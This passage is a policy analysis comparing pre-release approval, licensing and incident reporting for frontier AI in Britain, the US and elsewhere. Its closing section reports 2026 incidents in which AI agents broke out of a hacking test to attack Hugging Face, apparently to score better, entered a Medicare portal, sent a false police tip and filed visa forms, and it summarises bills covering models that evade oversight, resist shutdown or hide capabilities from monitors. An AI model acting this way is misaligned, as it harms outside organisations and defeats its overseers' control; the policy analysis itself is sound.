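On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute would again get the most powerful models before release and was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government and the developers but would not promise that access would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

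### Why Britain has no frontier AI bill

In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed one partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Voluntary testing also gave them an argument for waiting, since the institute was getting access without a law and a bill might have lost it some goodwill. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers, Narayan still defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

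Parliament has become less patient. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model, require evidence of safety before release or stop a release. A backbench bill introduced in September would ban artificial superintelligence altogether, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

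The government is instead starting with incident reporting. It plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute would learn more about failures under such a rule but would not gain the power to prevent a release.

### Authority, staff and leverage

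India lacked the legal authority for its permission rule, and a statute alone would not have made the rule workable. The government announced its own AI safety institute only in January 2025, ten months after issuing the rule. Until then, officials would have had little technical basis for deciding whether a model was reliable enough, and they might have approved everything or judged models by the politics of their output.

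Vietnam has the authority and leaves most of the technical work to companies and registered assessment bodies, so the ministry needs fewer experts of its own. But if a provider wrongly classifies its system as low-risk, officials may not find out until someone complains or gets hurt.

Britain has the staff to evaluate powerful AI models. Bloomberg calls its institute the best-funded government agency that regularly does this work, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has recruited leading researchers despite paying less than private companies. The institute's expertise has made models safer without any legal power, because developers benefit from learning about faults before attackers do. That expertise did not help Britain when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States.

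A British law could fix part of that problem by making testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. A developer that wanted British customers would then have to cooperate. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so it could have ignored such a condition. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model with foreign testers, a British testing requirement could keep the model off the British market but could not get it tested. The UK would have even less influence over a foreign developer that published a model's weights, since people in Britain could download them even if the developer did no business there.

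## What would a licence for frontier models look like?

A licensing law would give a government the power to hold back a frontier model. Britain lacks that power, and the United States has so far had to rely on export law for it. Licensing laws have been proposed since 2023, but most proposals leave out details that would determine how strict the law is, such as what the developer submits, who tests the model, how long officials may take, what must be proved, where a developer can appeal a refusal, and what happens after release. Most of the leading bills of 2026 rely on audits and emergency orders rather than licences.

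### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself, and audits by independent experts.

Altman's support made some people suspicious, because licensing can protect the companies that already have a licence. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over millions of customers, but a start-up can't. Supporters usually reply that only the largest developers would need to apply. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a 2026 House bill gave much the same answer about their own rules, which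 increase with a developer's size. Size-based rules help small companies, but not a challenger that is just reaching the frontier and has to pay for its first application.

Informal control may favour incumbents even more. In May 2026, the blogger thezvi warned in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that informal government vetoes favour insiders and make planning impossible. He thought a formal system could be justified if it covered only the biggest models of the leading developers and was hard to abuse.

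Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published a fuller design, *Frontier AI Regulation*, in July 2023. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. Before release, a developer would assess a model's risks, let outsiders examine the model, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. After release, the developer would keep checking the model for new abilities. The standards matter most in this design because officials can't judge an application without them.

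In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, controlling data and reporting incidents. The invented company could therefore qualify largely by having good procedures. The framework did not set a pass mark for the model itself, a deadline for officials or a route of appeal.

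### A duty to be tested, but not to pass

Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill with much more detail about testing. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the invented company would go through these steps:

1. It takes steps to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which brings it into a programme run by the Department of Energy.
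2. It gives the department whatever the programme needs, which may include the model's code, training data and weights.
3. The department offers classified tests, in which skilled testers try to get past the safeguards. It also arranges independent assessments where feasible.
4. The department gives the company a formal report on the risks and safety measures it has identified.
5. The company may release the model if it has taken part and handed over the material.

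Under the bill, a company that cooperated could release a model that did badly in every test. The bill sets no time limit for the tests and leaves unclear whether the company has to wait for the report.

A developer that refused to cooperate would be fined at least $1 million a day. Over a year, that is at least $365 million, more than a third of the invented company's revenue. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) therefore calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, even though the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers. The *Review* predicts that the scheme will turn into active regulation.

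Within 360 days, the department would have to use what it had learned from the tests to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. Testing before licensing makes sense if officials don't yet know what a safe model should score. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

But the department would need experts to do this work, and the bill provides no new money for them. The department would also have to estimate the likelihood of very different dangers, from weaponisation by terrorists to "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets. Testers can measure how well a model hacks by setting it a task, but they can't measure its effect on a labour market in a laboratory.

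In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue against adopting FDA-style licensing yet, partly because governments lack the expertise. They say governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, and that early rules are hard to change if they turn out to be wrong. They would spend heavily on preparing the government to regulate, but delay strict rules until the need for them is clear.

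*Certified Safe* supports approval but also recommends preparing first. It makes three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should seriously pursue before they apply approval to frontier models. The two sides agree on much of the immediate work but disagree about whether to plan for a licence now. That depends on how soon dangerous models arrive compared with the years it takes to build an agency.

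### From licences to emergency orders

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish their risk assessments before releasing a model, and licensed auditors would have checked them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could have cost $1 million a day.

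Unlike most other proposals, the draft also contained something close to a standard of proof. Under *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the size and probability of both.

This standard is clear but very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would meet the standard. If the chance were 3%, the expected damage would be $30 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 3% chance.

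The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Developers could release models without asking permission. But the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals possible, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk. A developer that broke an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

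The FRONTIER Act differs from a licence mainly in how it treats a model when nobody knows how dangerous it is. The Act lets the model go on sale unless the secretary can find an imminent danger, whereas a licence would keep it off the market until the developer had satisfied officials.

The largest developers would need assessments from private verification organisations, which may become too close to the developers they assess. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose customers. To address this, the bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. The 2023 Senate framework proposed conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff to address the same risk within government. Neither measure would stop a regulator with too little expertise of its own from relying on the developers' expertise.

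Staffing is a problem here too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the office's many tasks, which include licensing the verifiers, defining when a change to a model is substantial, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Under a full licence, the office would also have to judge every new frontier model by a deadline.

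Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A completely new system has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would probably not cover its launch.

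Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an approval system in September. Their bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

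The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might find that some models already on sale meet this definition. The department would then have to ban the most capable models instead of licensing them.

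| | Senate framework (2023) | Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER Act (2026) | Sanders-Casar bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | Details of its models and safety programmes | Code, data and weights on request | Published framework and model reports | Left to the new department |
| Who tests | The developer, subject to audits | Department of Energy | The developer, with outside verifiers for the largest | The developer or department, under rules still to come |
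| Time limit for officials | None stated | None | No approval needed; emergency orders expire | None stated |
| Standard of proof | None stated | None; the developer only has to cooperate | The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk | Left to the new department |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | Courts must handle cases about emergency orders quickly | None stated |
| After release | Incident reporting | No separate duty to report incidents | Incident reporting and yearly audits | Monitoring throughout a model's life |

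Developers have joined the calls for binding rules. Anthropic asked for a statutory process when it withdrew Fable 5, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Altman asked for licences in 2023, yet in 2026 he objected when the government approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. These positions are consistent if he wants a licence with public rules.

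### What makes approval work for drugs

People who want licences for AI often point to the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experimentation and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

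The product being licensed is hard to define. Every tablet of an approved drug should contain the same substance in the same dose, but a frontier model's behaviour changes when a business gives it new instructions, connects it to a bank account or trains it further. A licence could cover only certain uses or require a new application after a major change, but officials would have to decide which changes are major.

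Second, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects no more than 1 in 1,000 similar patients. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, the same calculation would be misleading, because attackers don't choose their methods at random but keep looking for one that works.

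Third, the risks can spread. A drug's side effects mostly affect only the patient who took it, but someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can publish the method for others to use.

Finally, many actors shape an AI product. A drug company can normally answer for its whole product, but with AI one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third use it in a hospital. The FDA has had this difficulty with medical products built on general-purpose models.

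Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are more optimistic. They would require approval at three points: before training, before the developer offers access through an API, and before it publishes the weights. The hypothetical company could then get approval for its API and still need separate approval to publish the weights.

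Proposals for licensing frontier models also draw on nuclear power. An American reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence, and must have features that prevent accidents. For AI, the equivalent might be computers cut off from the internet and protections against copying the weights out. This comparison avoids some of the problems with the comparison to drug approval, because inspectors can check protections without predicting what every user will do. However, nuclear engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than anyone understands how a frontier model does.

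### Open weights and foreign rivals

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a licensing authority. It can suspend a chatbot after approving it, but it cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A cautious official may therefore refuse to license most open-weight models. Researchers and small companies would then lose models that they can study, change and run on their own machines.

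Under a strict American licence, many users would probably turn to Chinese models, which the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes as the global default for open-weight AI. The institute cites independent tests in which these models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones, so the licence could leave users with less secure models than before.

The institute instead proposes that American developers get the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats, in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute accepts that few models would be both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish. Someone would still have to decide when a model is safe enough, but a developer could refuse the trade and release nothing.

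Foreign competition is also an argument against licences for closed models. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting developers in democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. Mark and Scher reply that controlling releases could strengthen the United States by keeping valuable technology from its rivals. Both can be right, because a licence can keep a dangerous American model away from a foreign attacker but can't stop a foreign laboratory from building an equal one a year later. So the argument for a licence depends partly on how useful the extra time would be to defenders.

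China may also move further toward licensing. A model law led by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk AI activities. A second draft, from the China University of Political Science and Law, recommends closer control of advanced systems and broader rules on liability. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that neither draft has legal force and that the government has not published one of its own. A licence based on risk could cover powerful systems that are exempt from model filing because the public can't use them.

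### What US law allows

If the US government refused a developer a licence, the developer could argue that the government was restricting its speech. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping someone from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards.

The best-known software case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and never completed the rehearing because the government relaxed the rules. According to SAN, courts have since protected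 code only when it resembles ordinary communication and its expressive value outweighs its function.

The answer may therefore differ for each part of a model:

- **Code:** Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which researchers can use to explain ideas to each other.
- **Weights:** They think it probably doesn't protect these. People can't read billions of numbers as an argument, although publishing them might still express something.
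- **Outputs:** They expect protection for text that a person uses a model to create, but not for the model as a speaker with its own rights.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights, but advises Congress to build free-speech protections into any licence. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected, and any restraint before the court's decision had to be brief. The Court has been more lenient with permits that don't depend on content, such as those for events in a park.

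If judges applied the film rules to AI, the licensing law would have to include the deadline and the appeal. The burden of proof would be harder to settle, because drug law requires the company to prove that its product is safe, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to prove that a refusal is justified. Congress could reduce the conflict by basing refusals on measured abilities, such as breaking into computers, and never on the opinions in a model's answers. An American court would be very unlikely to uphold test questions about politics like China's.

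Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licence with proper procedures. They think rules that keep AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts will not read a vague or old statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic and political importance. A president who relied on export law alone to create a general licensing system would therefore have a weak legal case. A new statute would solve that problem, but rule-making would still be slow, which Mark and Scher consider the largest obstacle. An agency may need a year or more to propose a rule, collect comments and defend it, and developers may release several new models in that time.

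The law would also have to state when a developer becomes entitled to a licence, because the government generally can't take away that entitlement without a fair procedure. A company suspended after launch would probably have a stronger claim to a hearing than one still waiting for its first decision.

### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The 2025 evaluation bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its programme may return in a larger law, since a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office contains sections with the same headings. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Ted Lieu, its sponsor, wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January.

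Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may continue without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is part of a policy framework that Senator Mark Warner released in July. It would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

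Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Since Trump opposes rules that might slow the industry, a licensing law would need considerable Republican support. Some Republicans already support audits and emergency powers.

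## When does approval before release work better than reporting after harm?

Approval before release is justified when a dangerous model could do great damage before anyone acted on a report, or when nobody could undo the release. Neither is true of most AI products, and for those incident reporting is the less burdensome choice. The best-known AI incidents of 2026 don't fit either approach well, because they happened while developers were testing models or using them internally.

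### Safety rules and liability

Economists have studied a closely related choice between safety rules that apply before an accident and liability, which makes whoever caused the accident pay afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four things that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

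Liability mostly makes better use of knowledge than approval does, because a developer understands its own model better than officials do and can choose the cheapest precautions, though officials may know more about foreign attackers. Liability also costs less to run, because courts are needed only after an accident, while a licensing office has to examine harmless models too.

Companies' limited ability to pay, by contrast, favors approval before release. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $5 billion can lose no more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend $200 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage worth 50 times its cost.

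Lawsuits are also unlikely after some of the worst harms. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no record of it either.

Shavell concluded that liability is suited to ordinary accidents and direct rules to large hazards to health or the environment. By this reasoning, courts can deal with a chatbot that gives a customer bad tax advice, but not with a model that helps someone cause a disaster. Incident reporting has similar weaknesses to liability. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to a model, and then an official or a court has to act.

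Governments often combine approval before release with liability after harm. A drug company, for example, needs approval to sell a drug and can still be sued over it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) argues that using both is generally better than using either alone, because officials know too little to set perfect rules and some companies escape paying for the harm they cause.

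Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine safety regulation with liability for harm, even if every company can pay and every victim sues. Under negligence law, a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the company has to guess beforehand how much care the court will expect.

In their model, a company chooses a level of precaution, x, at a cost of C(x). The expected harm, A(x), falls as precaution rises. The best level for society minimises C(x) + A(x). The company pays for the harm only with probability R(x), the chance that a court finds its precaution inadequate, so it minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x) instead.

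The difference can push a company either way. Suppose a developer has done the amount of testing that is best for society, so that another $1 million of testing would reduce expected harm by exactly $1 million. Expected harm now stands at $4 million, and there is a 50% chance that a court would find the developer negligent after an accident. These invented numbers give two cases:

| | Courts' standard is well known | Courts' standard is very uncertain |
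|---|---|---|
| Saving because there is less harm to pay for | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Fall in the chance of being found negligent | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Saving from that fall | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Total saving from $1 million of testing | $1.3 million | $580,000 |
| Result | The developer tests more than is best | The developer tests less than is best |

Frontier AI is closer to the second case, since courts have hardly begun to decide what a careful developer does. Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of such uncertainty in a 1987 draft. A minimum standard set in advance can correct the problem, but they found that it should be lower than the standard a government would choose without liability, because the threat of lawsuits already produces some precaution. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the proof needs one more mild assumption.

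The lower standard makes sense only if lawsuits are a real threat. They add little deterrence when a disaster would cause many times more damage than the developer could pay for, so preventing one depends mostly on the standard set in advance.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

After an incident report, a developer can switch off a model that it hosts itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the weights have been published, the developer can't switch off other people's copies, so the report can only be used to warn potential victims.

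Refusing a release is easier to reverse than allowing one, since officials can still approve the weights six months later. People lose six months of benefits, which may be substantial, but a government that is unsure about a set of weights may still gain by waiting. If nobody runs new tests or repairs vulnerable computers in the meantime, however, the decision will be just as hard after the delay.

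### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Developers plan to release 100 models, and 2 of them are dangerous. A review catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 98. On average, it blocks 1.2 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones, so about four out of five blocked models are harmless.

Suppose the review delays every model, at a cost to society of $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. Blocking harmless models costs another $200 million each, or $980 million in total. The review therefore costs about $2 billion.

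The benefit of a review before release depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how much of that harm would happen before a report led to action. Incident reporting could prevent the rest without a review. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, with 20% of it occurring before anyone acted, the review would prevent 1.2 × $10 billion × 20%, or $2.4 billion, of harm.

| Harm from one dangerous model | Share of harm before a report leads to action | Cost of delay per model | Harm the review prevents | Cost of the review | Cheaper for society |
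|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | $10 million | $0.24 billion | $1.98 billion | Reporting alone |
| $10 billion | 10% | $10 million | $1.2 billion | $1.98 billion | Reporting alone |
| $10 billion | 20% | $10 million | $2.4 billion | $1.98 billion | Review plus reporting |
| $10 billion | 20% | $30 million | $2.4 billion | $3.98 billion | Reporting alone |
| $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | $1.2 billion | $1.98 billion | Reporting alone |
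| $10 billion | 100% | $10 million | $12 billion | $1.98 billion | Review plus reporting |

The 100% rows roughly represent models with open weights, where a report comes too late to stop anything. For these models, review before release is clearly better if the possible harm is large, but not if it is only $1 billion. If the developer can switch the model off, the better choice depends on small differences in numbers that nobody can currently measure.

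The result also depends on how many models are dangerous. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the review would prevent a twentieth as much harm at almost the same cost, which is a reason to review only the models most likely to be dangerous. The 60% figure is also only as reliable as the capability tests it is based on.

Even with the review, 0.8 dangerous models reach the market on average, so a country that requires approval still needs incident reporting. The review may also lead developers to build safer models because they know officials will test them, a benefit the example leaves out.

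### Errors and delay in drug approval

Drug regulators have long made the mistakes of delaying useful drugs and approving unsafe ones, and researchers have tried to measure the effects of both. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

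By that estimate, the faster reviews were well worth the added risk. But the study compares slower and faster approval, so it doesn't show that patients would be better off if approval weren't required.

Many problems also emerge only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Later safety problems led to a new boxed warning, an official safety notice or a withdrawal for 71 of them (32%), though only three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first of these actions was 4.2 years. Most frontier models are in use for less time than that, so an AI regulator would have to find problems much faster.

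Drug regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a dangerous drug, its victims can name them at a hearing in Congress, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it would have saved them. Officials who licensed AI models would probably feel the same pressure to delay.

### Who must report what, and how fast

Most existing duties to report AI incidents depend on serious harm:

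| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
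| EU Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |

Article 73 will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Code's deadlines apply to a first report, and the developer sends more detail later.

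California's duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to be covered by most of SB 53. Members of the public can also report incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

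A company can be frank more easily if its incident report is kept secret. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a good report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. A prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would want the same facts. But secrecy also means that other developers and possible victims learn less.

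### What crash reports revealed about automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. Under the 2025 version of this requirement, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes.

Taken together, crash reports can reveal a fault that no single crash would show. Waymo's driverless cars had a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, and each collision looked minor. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and a year later Waymo announced a software recall covering about 1,200 vehicles.

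The order also lets NHTSA punish incomplete reports. After the San Francisco crash in October 2023, Cruise did not mention in its reports to the agency that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The data are much less useful for comparing companies. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. AI incident reports will have the same problem, because a developer that records everything its agents do will find more incidents than a careless competitor and may therefore look more dangerous.

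### The federal bills

U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require much earlier warnings than the state laws. The Commerce Department would decide which models it covers, mainly by their capabilities. A developer would have seven days to report after it knows or reasonably believes that one of the following has happened:

- A model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems.
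- Someone steals the weights, or comes close to doing so, or the model tries to copy them out itself.
- A model proves able to help with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or to speed up AI research in a way that threatens national security or public safety.
- One of these dangers was likely to cause serious harm, and only luck or other outside circumstances prevented it.

The third item applies even if a model has not been released or caused harm. A developer that found in testing that its new model could help make a biological weapon would have to tell the department within a week, which might be months before launch. The bill would not let officials block the launch, but they would at least know about the danger.

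To encourage honesty, the bill bars courts from using a report as evidence against the developer, and bars governments from using it for regulation or enforcement. Victims could still sue using information they obtained elsewhere. Officials could also use a report to prevent a risk to national security, but it is unclear how that differs from regulation. The maximum penalty for breaking the law would be $2 million a day.

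Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu also sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have 15 days to report an incident of one of these types:

- A system sabotages an order to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides what it can do, or is doing, from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
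- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Department of Homeland Security could then order a response in proportion to the incident, from suspending one user to shutting the system down. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to court. The order would remain in force while the department reconsidered, and ignoring it could cost the company $20 million a day.

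The original FRONTIER Act would also have counted some events as incidents even if they caused no harm. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, these included unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that combines reporting with a narrow power to block a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to block the model, but only if it was likely to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the near future. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts notes that none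 of the recently disclosed incidents caused harm on that scale.

Congress has not passed any of these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### How both approaches would have handled the incidents of 2026

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. They were apparently trying to do better on the test. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists some of the other incidents from the same months that became public later, including an OpenAI intrusion into an Australian government Medicare portal and attacks by Google's Gemini on three companies during testing. Hoefer describes two more, in which Anthropic models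 sent real forms to the US State Department and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
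| OpenAI agents enter the Medicare portal | June | The Australian government was told in September |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | Anthropic disclosed them in October |
| An Anthropic model sends the false police tip | July | The police were told in early October |

Approval before public release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. KQED reports that the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. The administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch days before, and officials had no launch of the unreleased model to review. Even a very good test of either model would not have shown how well OpenAI isolated its test computers from the internet.

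An earlier check, closer to a laboratory inspection than a drug approval, could have helped if it had covered the test environment as well as the model. Before OpenAI gave agents a hacking task, officials might have required the company to prove that the agents could not leave the test environment.

California's reporting law did not help either. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's reporting triggers require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these.

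The federal bills would have had mixed results. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill exempts behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to produce it, and OpenAI could have pointed out that the agents were taking a hacking test, but attacking an outside company goes well beyond such a test.

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the bill wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, although the sponsors cited the attack when they announced the bill. They had drafted it before the attack became public, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming as work in "a controlled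 environment", so a lawyer could argue that a test no longer counts as red-teaming once the agents escape. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and that phrase probably still includes the attack.

Early reports might have prevented some of the later incidents. Anthropic's breaches began in April and the Gemini attacks happened in May. If the developers had noticed them immediately and warned the industry, OpenAI could have checked its own tests before July. This is the main argument for reporting near misses and minor breaches as well as disasters.

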